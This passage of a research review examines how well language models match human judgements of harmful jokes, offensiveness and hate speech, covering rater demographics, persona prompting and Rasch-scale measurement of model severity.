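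The sarcasm scores are also doubtful because the labels may not match the question the models were asked. Tripathi and colleagues describe every task as deciding whether a meme is abusive or benign, and say they prompted the untrained models to decide this. But the gold labels for the tweets record only whether each one is sarcastic. If the prompts matched that description, a model would have lost points for correctly calling a friendly sarcastic tweet benign. Training on the same labels would then have taught it to call sarcasm abusive, the mistake that language models already make on SarcasTraps.

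### Open and hidden harm in jokes

Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026), in *Harm or Humor*, tested whether models recognize harmful jokes when the harm is only implied. They collected 3,000 written jokes, 6,005 images and 1,202 short videos, mostly in English and Arabic. Seven raters labeled every item as safe or harmful, and each harmful one as explicit or implicit. Understanding an implicit joke takes some reasoning or cultural knowledge. In one example, a wife is "like a treasure" because finding her takes a map and a shovel. The raters agreed closely on what was harmful, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 to 0.87.

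These are the results for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. The last column follows from the other scores and the label counts.

| Jokes | Explicit harm caught | Implicit harm caught | Safe jokes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English text | 90% | 88% | 8% |
| Arabic text | 86% | 72% | 12% |
| English images | 89% | 50% | 14% |
| Arabic images | 47% | 42% | 8% |

In written English, GPT-5.2 caught hidden harm almost as often as open harm, so implied meaning alone was not a great obstacle. It was much better at catching open harm than hidden harm in Arabic text, and the gap was even larger in English images. It missed more than half of both kinds in Arabic images. Sharshar and colleagues suggest that models had trouble reading the text in these images and understanding the dialects.

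The comparison between text and images is less reliable than the comparison between languages, because the text and image prompts differed. The prompt for written jokes covered any "sensitive, offensive, inappropriate, or harmful content". The prompt for images listed hate, harassment, sexual content and other harms, and specified that benign jokes were not harmful. A dark joke without a clear victim could count as sensitive under the first prompt and benign under the second.

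The video results are even harder to interpret, because 86% of the videos were harmful. GPT-5 Pro had the highest F1 but classified 69% of the videos correctly, so flagging every video as harmful would have been more accurate.

Some of GPT-5.2's apparent errors on written jokes came from using a different standard of harm than the raters. One joke answers a question about whether having a penis is fun by saying that it has its ups and downs. The raters called it harmful because of the sexual innuendo. GPT-5.2 identified the innuendo but labeled the joke harmless because it demeaned nobody. The paper supports both answers, because its guideline counts any sexual theme that could cause discomfort as harmful, but elsewhere the paper requires that the joke use the theme to demean or target someone. By contrast, GPT-5.2 missed the point of a joke about crossing human and goat DNA, which ends with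 someone being thrown out of a zoo. It interpreted the joke only as wordplay about genetics, while the raters recognized a reference to bestiality.

Different standards for what counts as harmful may also explain why a newer model scored worse than an older one. Gemini 3 Pro detected 11% of the implicit harm in English images, compared with 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After reading some of its answers, Sharshar and colleagues concluded that Gemini 3 Pro often treated harmful jokes as benign humor. Researchers would need to ask the model what each joke meant before asking whether it was harmful, to find out whether it misread more jokes than the older model or judged more of them acceptable.

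## Whose judgements models match

Two people can understand a joke equally well and still disagree about whether it is harmful. These judgements vary with people's beliefs and, less strongly, with their demographics, so a model that agrees with people overall still agrees with some more than others.

### Beliefs and identities

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts contained harmless swearing, five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people without slurs or swearing, such as "Where is white history month?" The researchers gave no definitions because they wanted opinions. Afterwards, they asked the raters about their beliefs. The table shows how these beliefs correlated with ratings of the anti-Black posts.

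| Rater's beliefs | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racist beliefs (denying racial inequality or resenting minorities) | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

Raters' race mattered less than their racist beliefs. Black raters gave these posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5 and White raters gave them 3.59, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings, while race accounts for about 1%, partly because only 13% of the raters were Black.

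Conservatives and people with racist beliefs saw little wrong with these posts, but they were more likely than other raters to call posts in African American English toxic, so they weren't simply more lenient. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post, and people with racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts matched their ratings better than those of other raters.

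Most datasets have too few raters per text to compare how different groups judge it. In that second study, only two of each post's six raters were Black. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more ratings for each text, using conversations between people and chatbots. In the larger part, 173 raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with about 72 answers per question, according to Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*. The raters decided whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe for any reason, including violence, bias and false claims. The smaller part, DICES-350, has more than 100 ratings per conversation. With that many answers, researchers can tell whether a difference between, for example, older and younger raters is real or due to chance.

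### Which raters a model matches by default

Earlier studies disagreed about which group's judgements models match best. One found the closest match with White women, another with White people of either sex and a third with Asian Americans, while a test of GPT-4 on DICES found no clear pattern. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried to explain these contradictions in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*. They combined five datasets, including Measuring Hate Speech, SBIC and the posts from Sap's study, for a total of 219,359 labels. They then asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Solar, a small open model, the same questions as the raters, without naming any group.

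In an earlier version of the paper, Alipour and colleagues (2024) reported correlations of 0.47 to 0.85 between the first two models and the average rating. Adding Solar later lowered the bottom of the range to about 0.2. They also compared each rater with the average of the other people who rated the same posts. Models matched the average better than individual raters did in three datasets, and about as well in the other two. The comparison slightly favors the models, because each rater was compared with an average of fewer ratings, which is noisier.

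The table shows GPT-4o mini's correlation with the average rating from each group.

| Dataset | Men | Women | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sap's posts | 0.76 | 0.77 | – | 0.72 | – | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.67 |
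| SBIC | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Once the researchers allow for chance, the models match Black raters less well than White raters in every dataset. No other racial gap has the same direction throughout. The gap between White and Hispanic raters reverses in SBIC, as does the gap between men and women.

The Black–White gap in the table is probably larger than the true gap, because these datasets contain far fewer Black raters. Averages of fewer ratings are noisier, which lowers their correlation with a model's scores. Suppose any two raters' scores correlate at 0.4, whatever their race, and a model's scores correlate at 0.8 with the true average opinion. The model would correlate at about 0.68 with the average of four White raters but at only 0.51 with a single Black rater, even though it favors neither group.

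Alipour and colleagues also ran an analysis that avoids this problem. They checked whether the model chose exactly the same label as each rater, which it did about 60% of the time. They first related these matches to the rater's race and gender and to the dataset, then added other factors. The table converts their results to percentage points for a rater who would otherwise match the model 60% of the time.

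| Comparison | Race, gender and dataset only | With the other factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asian and White raters | −4.3 | −3.1 |
| Black and White raters | −1.7 | −2.9 |
| Hispanic and White raters | +1.2 | −1.1 (could be chance) |
| Women and men | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The added factors were how much raters disagreed about the text, how offensive the rater found it compared with other raters, how closely the rater agreed with people of the same race and gender, and the label. Any of these can make a model seem to agree more with one group than another. For example, models match raters less often on divisive texts, so a group that happened to receive more of them would seem to disagree more with the model. Controlling for these factors removed the apparent advantage of Hispanic raters and shrank the gap for Asian raters.

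The Black–White gap grew instead. One possible reason is that models agree more often with raters who take offense easily. If Black raters took offense more easily than White raters, this would have hidden part of the gap before the factors were added. But holding sensitivity constant can also remove too much. If a group finds certain jokes more offensive than other people do, that difference is part of the group's perspective.

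All of these gaps are small compared with the effect of the text. Making a text two standard deviations more divisive lowers the same rater's chance of matching the model from 60% to 21%. The direction of the gender gap depends on the measure, since correlations are slightly higher for women in four datasets, while exact matches are slightly more common for men.

Newer models show a similar racial gap. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models on how offensive, polite or intimate people find texts. They compared the probabilities a model gave to five possible answers with the spread of each group's answers. The models came closest to White and college-educated raters and matched men and women equally well. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between White and Black raters was about a fifth of a step on the five-point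 scale. For these models, the order of the groups by closeness stayed the same when the researchers allowed for the different numbers of raters, so noise doesn't fully explain that order.

### Answering as a member of a group

Researchers who can't recruit raters from a group sometimes use a model instead. They can ask it for one person's verdict, by having it answer as a Black woman would, or for a statistic, such as the share of Black women who would find a comment toxic. A model may do one of these tasks much better than the other.

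Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, tried the first approach on the public version of Measuring Hate Speech, which has about 136,000 labels from 8,472 raters. For every label, they gave Solar the rater's profile, including age, race, religion and politics, and asked it to judge the same comment. They then compared raters who had a trait with those who lacked it, for each group that the comments attacked.

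Among the human raters, 900 of 1,950 combinations of rater trait and target group showed a statistically significant difference in flagging, but only 65 did when Solar answered with the same profiles. Older human raters generally flagged more than younger ones. Transgender women were more likely than others to flag hate against gay, lesbian and bisexual people, and atheists were less likely to flag hate against deaf and blind people. Unlike Rasch measurement, the raw labels used in these comparisons can't separate a rater's sensitivity from how hateful the comment is.

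The researchers measured the direction and strength of each difference on a scale from −1 to 1. They counted only the cases in which the two groups' labels differed:

intensity = (cases where the trait's holders gave the more hateful label − cases where they gave the less hateful one) / all cases that differed

When Solar answered as a Christian, its intensity for comments about bisexual people was −0.84, meaning that where its labels differed from those it gave with other profiles, the "Christian" label was the less hateful one 92% of the time. Thirty-six combinations showed a significant difference among both people and Solar's personas, but the correlation between their intensities was −0.105, so Solar's differences were almost useless for predicting the direction or strength of the human ones. The researchers also tried three other small models, which did no better.

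Occhipinti and colleagues found that naming a group in the prompt can make a model's ratings match that group's ratings less closely. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each group's offensiveness ratings were from the average of all raters, and how far the ratings of instruction-trained models moved when the prompt named the group.

| Group named | Group's real difference | Change in the models' ratings |
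| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models overstated how much more offensive Black raters found the comments, and they predicted a difference for women that the women's own ratings didn't show. Naming the group in the prompt moved the models' answers about 0.3 points further from Black raters' answers on the five-point scale, and about half as far from women's and Asian raters' answers. In general, the more a group's profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the worse the model matched that group (a correlation of −0.93).

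The same profiles improved the match for every group in versions of the models from before instruction training. That training is therefore a likely source of the problem, although the earlier versions also matched people less well to begin with and so had more room to improve. Larger models didn't respond better to profiles than smaller ones.

Closed models have this problem too. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) includes an offensiveness test with GPT-5.2 and reports that when the model is assigned an identity, its answers match the judgements of people over 50 especially poorly. The paper recommends spending more of the human-labelling budget on groups that models represent poorly.

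### Predicting how a group will answer

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, studied the second approach, asking for a statistic. They used 120 comments, each judged by at least 50 members of the relevant group, who said whether they personally found it toxic. Other people and several language models then estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people had said yes, without seeing those answers.

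The researchers measured the squared error of the estimates. When a project averages *k* estimates, the expected error is:

error = bias² + *cV* + (1 − *c*)*V* / *k*

Bias is the average amount by which the estimates are too high or too low, *V* is how much individual estimates vary, and *c* is the correlation between the errors of different estimators. Asking more people shrinks only the last term, so averaging doesn't help if everyone misjudges the group in the same way.

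The GPT models made smaller errors than individual people when estimating how many members of each of the three groups would object. The models' estimates varied less and were less biased, while people tended to underestimate the number. People also made larger errors when predicting another gender's views, especially when women predicted men's answers. For women's views, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

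That result is less impressive than it sounds, because one person's yes or no is a very poor estimate of a percentage. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's yes counts as 100% and her no as 0%, so her answer is off by 40 or 60 points. The typical error (the root mean square) is about 49 points for one woman and 24 for the average of four, so a model only needs a typical error of about 24 points to match four women.

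Amin and colleagues found that models' errors on DICES-350 grew as they combined traits to define narrower groups, and were larger for Black raters than for White ones. Some of this may be noise, since a narrow group has fewer raters and its true average is less certain. Letting models reason at length sometimes increased their errors, especially for non-binary people. The written reasoning often shifted from estimating how the group would answer to applying a definition of toxicity, much as DeepSeek's R1 did in the study by Ni and colleagues.

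In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) gave both tasks to three small open models, using comments from Measuring Hate Speech. First, they told each model to adopt an identity, such as a man's or a woman's, and decide whether each comment was hate speech. The majority labels of real men and real women agreed with a kappa of 0.65. The kappa between a model's male and female personas was 0.68 for Nemo, 0.26 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.14 for Qwen 3.

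Piot and Parapar conclude that Nemo came closest to human patterns of disagreement, but it may not have represented men and women well, because two personas can disagree as often as real people do while disagreeing about different comments. The kappa between Nemo's male persona and the majority of all raters was −0.03, so they agreed about as often as they would by chance. The human figure is also hard to interpret because some comments had only two raters from each group, and two pairs of women would often disagree too.

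In the second task, the models kept their assigned identity but predicted how another group would answer. This greatly affected Llama, whose kappa with men's majority labels rose from 0.03 when it answered as a woman to 0.43 when it predicted men's answers from a woman's point of view. But its kappa with the majority of all raters rose almost as much, from 0.04 to 0.39, so the new instruction mostly improved its labels in general rather than its predictions of men's answers specifically.

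The gain disappeared in a larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. In the small version, it became a loss when the prompt gave the persona a detailed life history. Llama's predictions for men and women also agreed with each other more closely (0.86) than real men and women did. Piot and Parapar warn that this method may therefore erase real differences.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

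Amin and colleagues are more optimistic than Piot and Parapar mainly because they measured success differently. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men would call a comment toxic. A model that predicts 55% for both is off by only five points for each group, about as accurate as averaging the answers of nearly 100 women. It would do very well in Amin's main test but fail a test of whether it can detect the difference between men and women.

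Amin and colleagues also ran such a test, and their result agrees with the other study's. People's estimates captured the difference between men's and non-binary people's answers to each comment significantly better than most of the models' estimates did.

The two studies also had different setups. Amin and colleagues let models answer with a percentage, while Piot and Parapar required a yes or no, which hides the difference between an estimate of 60% and one of 80%. Amin and colleagues also included much larger models and compared the estimates with the opinions of at least 50 people per comment. Their results support using a model to estimate how a broad group will react on average, but neither study supports using one to find out where two groups disagree.

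### Whose judgment should count

Even with better estimates, someone has to decide whose judgement a model should match. The usual target is the average person. The argument for this is that a public website has to apply one standard to everyone, and if that standard follows what most people find unacceptable, users can predict it and a small faction can't impose its taste. The most serious objection is that the average includes people who share the prejudice in a post. In Sap's study, raters with racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist. Recruiting more of these raters would lower the average rating, even though the posts would be just as racist.

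A second possible target is the judgment of the people a comment attacks. They bear most of the harm, and they may recognize hostile references that others miss. But members of a group often disagree, so someone has to decide which of them to ask, and a group could treat fair criticism as an attack. For each of 29 groups, Giorgi and colleagues compared how members and other raters judged comments about that group. Members flagged significantly more hate than other raters in ten groups and significantly less in six. Judging by Occhipinti and colleagues' results, asking a model to answer as a member is a poor substitute for asking members. Amin and colleagues defend the use of models' estimates but accept that some decisions require the people affected to take part, even when a model's estimate would be more accurate.

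The third option is to let each user set a personal threshold. Someone who enjoys crude jokes could see them while another user hides them. Personal thresholds also allow for differences within groups. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found that demographic traits predict a person's ratings less well than that person's earlier ratings do. But a comment can harm people who never see it. If the target of a threat hides it, other users can still read it and act on it. Some hate speech is also illegal, whatever an individual reader thinks of it. Personal thresholds therefore suit swearing and crude jokes much better than threats or calls for violence.

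## Measuring hatefulness as a scale

Before users or moderators can choose a threshold, they need a score that shows how hateful a comment is, not just whether most raters called it hateful. Kennedy and colleagues designed the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to provide such a score. The score combines raters' answers to ten questions, most with five possible answers, on a scale that runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide.

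### Ten questions instead of one

The researchers began by describing what comments at different points on the scale would look like:

| Level | What the comment does |
| --- | --- |
| 5. Genocide | Supports killing all or many members of a group |
| 4. Violence | Threatens or supports hurting or killing members of a group |
| 3. Dehumanization | Denies a group's humanity, for example by comparing it to insects or a disease |
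| 2. Hostility | Opposes a group, for example with slurs, profanity or insults |
| 1. Bias | Shows bias or prejudice against a group |
| 0. Neutral | Refers to a group harmlessly |
| −1. Counterspeech | Answers hate speech in order to weaken it |
| −2. Support | Expresses respect, pride or solidarity |

They then wrote questions to separate these levels. Raters said how negative the comment was, how respectful it was toward the group it concerned, whether it attacked or defended that group, and whether it presented the group as inferior or superior. In five more questions, they agreed or disagreed that the comment insulted, humiliated or dehumanized the group, called for violence against it, or called for killing large numbers of its members. The tenth question was whether the comment contained hate speech, and raters could answer yes, no or unclear.

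The ten questions include both easy and hard ones, as an exam should. Almost any hostile comment counts as negative, so the sentiment question separates hostile comments from neutral ones but doesn't separate insults from death threats. Few comments call for mass killing, and a yes to that question puts a comment near the top of the scale.

Asking each rater ten questions also gives researchers more information when a comment has few raters. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) used only the overall hate speech question for 3,000 of the corpus's comments. These had 7,082 votes, or about 2.4 per comment, and 379 comments had tied votes. The answers to the other nine questions could still show which of two such comments is more hateful.

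### The Rasch model

Adding up the ten answers would be simple, but the total would depend on who happened to rate the comment. Kennedy and colleagues instead used a many-facet Rasch model. In education, researchers use such models to separate the quality of students' work from the strictness of the examiners who mark it. The equation is:

log(chance of an answer / chance of the next less hateful answer) = comment score − item difficulty − rater severity − step threshold

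The left side is the log-odds that a rater picks, for example, "agree" over "neither disagree nor agree". When it is 0, the two answers are equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the odds of the more hateful answer by about 2.7. The researchers number the answers so that a higher number always means more hateful, however the question is worded.

On the right side, the comment score is the quantity the researchers want, and a higher score means a more hateful comment. Item difficulty is how hateful a comment has to be before raters choose the stronger answers to a question, so it is high for genocide and low for disrespect. Rater severity is how hateful a comment has to be before a particular rater chooses those answers. The term is confusing because a rater with high severity chooses them less often, just as a severe examiner gives fewer marks. The step threshold is the added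 difficulty of moving up to a particular answer, since "strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree".

Suppose a comment has a score of 0.5, and a rater with a severity of 0.5 decides whether it is insulting. To keep the example short, the question has only three answers. Its difficulty is −0.5, and its thresholds are −1 for the step from "disagree" to "neither" and 1 for the step from "neither" to "agree". The log-odds are:

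- "neither" over "disagree": 0.5 − (−0.5) − 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5, which means odds of 4.48
- "agree" over "neither": 0.5 − (−0.5) − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which means odds of 0.607

The three answers are therefore in the proportions 1, 4.48 and 2.72 (4.48 × 0.607). Dividing each by their total, 8.20, gives the first row of the table. The second row is for a rater with a severity of −0.5, and the third is for the first rater answering a question about genocide that has a difficulty of 2.5 and the same thresholds.

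| Question and rater | Disagree | Neither | Agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insulting? Severity 0.5 | 12% | 55% | 33% |
| Insulting? Severity −0.5 | 3% | 37% | 60% |
| Calls for genocide? Severity 0.5 | 81% | 18% | Under 1% |

The researchers have only the answers, so they use software to find the scores, difficulties, severities and thresholds that make those answers most likely. If two raters judge different comments and give identical answers, but one rater's severity is 1 point higher, that rater's comment gets a score 1 point higher, because that rater needed a more hateful comment to give the same answers.

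This works only if the raters' comments overlap. If one person reads only vicious comments and another only mild ones, nobody can tell whether the first person flags more readily or read worse comments. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each rater 20 comments from across the expected range and six from the shared reference set. They also spread every comment over four batches, which links all the raters in a single network.

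This method requires each rater to be consistent, but raters don't have to agree with each other. Under the model, the two raters in the example should often give different answers about the insult. Kennedy and colleagues therefore object to using agreement between raters as the main sign of a dataset's quality, since raters can also agree because they share a bias.

The comment scores had a reliability of 94%, which means that about 6% of their variation is noise. The scores are precise enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. The severity estimates were also 94% reliable, so some people really do flag comments more readily than others.

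The researchers also trained RoBERTa to predict the ten answers from a comment's text, then converted its predictions into a score, which had a correlation of 0.843 with the raters' score. A version trained to predict the score directly reached 0.839, so predicting the ten answers hardly improved accuracy, but it lets users see why a comment scored high. Perspective's toxicity score had a correlation of 0.655, and its identity-attack score only 0.423, even though identity attack is closer in meaning to hate speech. The identity-attack score may have done worse because the scale extends to supportive speech, which also mentions identities, and in HateCheck that score often flagged harmless mentions.

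### Nine language models on the human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer the same ten questions, using the original wording and putting all ten in one prompt. The models ranged from Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, to newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

They first fitted a Rasch model to the language models' answers alone, for 5,990 comments, and compared the resulting scores with those from human raters. The rank correlation was 0.916, so the two scales put the comments in much the same order. If the human scores for these comments also have a reliability of 94%, even a perfect labeler could reach a correlation of only about 0.97.

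Comments from an ordinary feed would probably be harder to rank, because Kennedy and colleagues deliberately collected many comments that looked supportive or very hateful and fewer that looked neutral. Sachdeva and Boudol also removed some confusing comments by keeping only those where at least 75% of the raters agreed on which group the comment was about.

A model and a person can rank comments in the same order but differ in how hateful a comment must be before they flag it. To measure this difference, the researchers fixed the comment scores and item difficulties at the values from the human ratings and estimated each model's severity from the 70 reference comments. The last column of the table converts severity into the probability that the model chooses the more hateful of two neighboring answers when a rater with a severity of 0 would be equally likely to choose either.

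| Model | Severity | Chance of the more hateful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 56% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 78% |

All nine models flag more readily than the median human rater. This is not necessarily a fault in any one model, since half of human raters do too. But a website that replaced a varied group of raters with any of these models would flag more content, slightly more with GPT-5.4 and much more with Llama.

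More capable models tend to flag content less readily. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the severity of 33 models and compared it with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.52 (p = 0.0015), so capability accounts for about 27% of the variance in severity. The p-value probably understates the uncertainty, because many of the models come from the same few companies and share methods and data. There are also clear exceptions, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a much higher index score than GPT-5.4 but flags slightly more readily.

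Sachdeva and Boudol suggest three possible causes: changes in training over time, the spread of models that reason before answering, and better judgment. The correlation can't distinguish between them. It also comes from models available by May 2026, so it is weak evidence of how readily the stronger models released since then will flag content.

### Broad about hate speech, literal about genocide

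Giving a model a single severity value assumes that it is equally strict on every question. To check this, Sachdeva and Boudol added a correction for each model on each question. Of the 90 corrections, 30 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce five to nine, depending on the cutoff.

Every model flagged comments as hate speech more readily than its answers to the other questions would predict. On the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the models generally flagged comments less readily than predicted. They seem to call a comment hate speech whenever hostile words appear near the name of a group, but to read the most severe questions literally. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that safety training makes the models so ready to label comments hate speech, but they didn't test this.

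Their examples make it less clear that the models are at fault on the most severe questions. One comment swears at an immigrant and tells them to learn the language. About 65% of people said that it dehumanized the target, compared with two of the nine models. But the question's example of dehumanizing is comparing someone to an animal, and Kennedy and colleagues use a nearly identical comment to illustrate hostility, one level below dehumanization. By the scale's definitions, the seven models that disagreed with most people were right.

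Another comment describes violence against disabled people. Almost 90% of both people and models said it called for violence, but 75% of people said it called for genocide, compared with only one of the nine models. The genocide question was about the deliberate killing of a large group of people. Many people may have used it to express how appalling they found the comment, while the models answered the question as written.

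The table shows agreement on each question for the 70 reference comments. The first two columns give Krippendorff's alpha among people and among models. The last column gives the average kappa between a model and the median human answer. This version of kappa penalizes large differences more than small ones.

| Question | Among people | Among models | Model and median person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
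| Respect | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Sentiment | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Insult | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Violence | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Attack or defend | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Status (inferior or superior) | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Genocide | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Humiliation | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Dehumanization | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Hate speech overall | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The models matched people least on the overall hate speech question, although they agreed with each other more closely on it than on almost any other. Yes-or-no tests on this corpus use that question, so they test models where the models differ most from people. The same models would score considerably better if the tests used the label "disrespectful" instead.

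*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result from another yes-or-no test, on text written by language models. GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched human labels on 86.4% of 7,838 texts. The model called 748 texts hateful that people had labeled not hateful, and made the opposite mistake on 270. If most of the texts were harmless, these counts exaggerate its tendency to over-flag, because it had more chances to flag a harmless text than to miss a hateful one.

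### When the steps are out of order

On a well-made answer scale, each step up requires a higher score than the one before it. In the worked example, the thresholds were −1 and 1. If they were reversed, the chances of "disagree", "neither" and "agree" would be 23%, 14% and 63% instead of 12%, 55% and 33%. "Neither" would never be the most likely answer, whatever the comment's score, so as comments became more hateful, the most likely answer would change directly from "disagree" to "agree".

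Sachdeva and Boudol found that the thresholds in the models' answers were in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation, and attack or defend. One step was out of order for insult and status. The thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide had no consistent order, so the five answers didn't work as five increasing degrees.

The models nevertheless agreed well on two of these three questions, with an alpha of 0.76 for violence and 0.72 for dehumanization. Alpha measures only whether the models give similar answers to the same comment. If all nine jumped from "strongly disagree" to "agree" at the same point, they would agree perfectly, even though the answers in between would carry almost no information. The agreement figures come from the 70 reference comments and the thresholds from the other 5,990, so they describe different answers. Still, the contrast is too large to dismiss for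 that reason.

The problem may lie more with the questions than with the models. A comment either calls for mass killing or it doesn't, so "neither disagree nor agree" is hard to interpret. People had similar trouble. To make the human scale work, researchers reduced five of the ten questions (status, dehumanization, violence, genocide and overall hate speech) to two answers each, and merged some answers on three others. The best-known alternative to a yes-or-no label therefore uses yes-or-no answers for half of its questions. It still keeps much of the detail that a single yes-or-no label loses, because those questions cover different degrees of hatefulness.

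### Reversing the questions and comparing target groups

Sachdeva and Boudol also checked whether severity depended on the order of the questions. The original prompt starts with sentiment and works up to genocide. The reversed version starts with genocide and puts sentiment eighth, leaving the last two questions in place. Most models flagged less readily with the reversed order, but the change was statistically significant only for Grok, MiniMax, GPT-OSS and Llama, the four models with the lowest capability scores.

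The effect was largest for GPT-OSS, whose odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.84 times as high with the original question order as with the reversed order. If GPT-OSS had been equally likely to choose either of two neighboring answers in the original order, reversing the questions would have lowered its chance of choosing the more hateful one from 50% to about 35%, or 1 / (1 + 1.84). MiniMax had the smallest of the four significant effects, and its chance would have fallen to about 43%.

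The reversed prompt also left out the example of comparing people to animals from the question about dehumanization, so the change in wording may have caused part of the shift. The researchers didn't try the reversed order on people, who might also be harder to shock after being asked about genocide.

Asking each question in a separate prompt had little effect on most models. The severities of GPT-5.4, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Kimi and GPT-OSS moved by less than 0.2. The exception was MiniMax, whose severity fell from −0.40 to −1.03, so it flagged much more readily when given one question at a time.

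The models' severity also depended on which group a comment was about. The researchers estimated how far each of the nine models departed from its usual severity for each of 14 groups, and 82 of the 126 results were significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. They generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. Most of the more capable models flagged comments about Black people less readily than expected, while all the less capable ones flagged them more readily. The group affected Llama and Grok the most.

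These results show where models differ from human raters, but not whether the models or the raters are biased, because the expected answers come from the human scores. If people underrate hostility toward Muslims, a model that treats every group equally will seem too quick to flag it. The comments also vary in topic and wording from group to group. Wang and Song avoided both problems by changing only the group named in a sentence, though their sentences were much simpler than real comments. With thousands of comments, even small differences can be statistically significant.

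A website using a model's scores would need a separate correction for each group and question, and enough human labels to estimate all of them. Subtracting the model's average difference in severity from every score would be enough only if the model differed from people in severity alone. With that single correction, the model would still flag too many comments about Muslims and too few about gay people.

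### Which answers track people's ratings

The ten answers can also help researchers find where a model's judgments differ from people's. *Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations* (Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2026) compared human answers with those of small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, open models from 2024. The models' answers correlated strongly with people's on insult, humiliation, and attack or defend. On respect, sentiment and overall hate speech, the models tended to give lower ratings when people gave higher ones.

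Jradi and colleagues say the models recognize explicit behavior but go wrong on evaluation. Taken literally, the result would mean that the models recognized insults but rated insulting comments as respectful. That would be very strange, because human raters' answers about insult and respect are almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.89.

A mismatch in how the answers were coded would explain it better. In the survey questions that Sachdeva and Boudol reproduce, the most hateful answer comes first for sentiment ("strongly negative"), respect ("strongly disrespectful"), and hate speech ("yes"), but last for insult, humiliation, and attack or defend. Jradi and colleagues got opposite results on exactly these two sets of questions.

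In the Rasch model, higher numbers must mean more hateful on every question, so researchers have to reverse the numbering where the most hateful answer comes first. If they do this for the human answers but number the language models' answers from 1 to 5 in the order printed, an answer of "strongly negative" gets the highest number when people give it and the lowest when a language model does. A language model that agreed with people on every comment would then get a correlation of −1 on that question.

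The results from newer models also point to coding. In Sachdeva and Boudol's test, models matched people best on the sentiment and respect questions, with kappas of 0.90 and 0.92. But those were different models, so the older ones may have had a real weakness. For example, they may have picked answers further down the list for more hateful comments, without taking enough account of the answers' meaning.

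Reversing the order of the answers would help to separate these explanations. If the models understand the questions, they will still choose the same words rather than the same positions. The question about status offers another check, because its answers also begin with the most hateful one, "strongly inferior", so a coding mismatch should invert its results too.

The main practical result from Jradi and colleagues holds despite the inversion. They combined the models' answers into an estimate of the human hate speech score, using a regression that gave more weight to confident answers and could give inverted answers a negative weight. The best version explained 71% of the variation in the human scores (R² = 0.71) and did better than asking a model directly for a verdict. Some of that advantage may come from fitting the regression to human scores, which corrects for how readily a model flags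 content.

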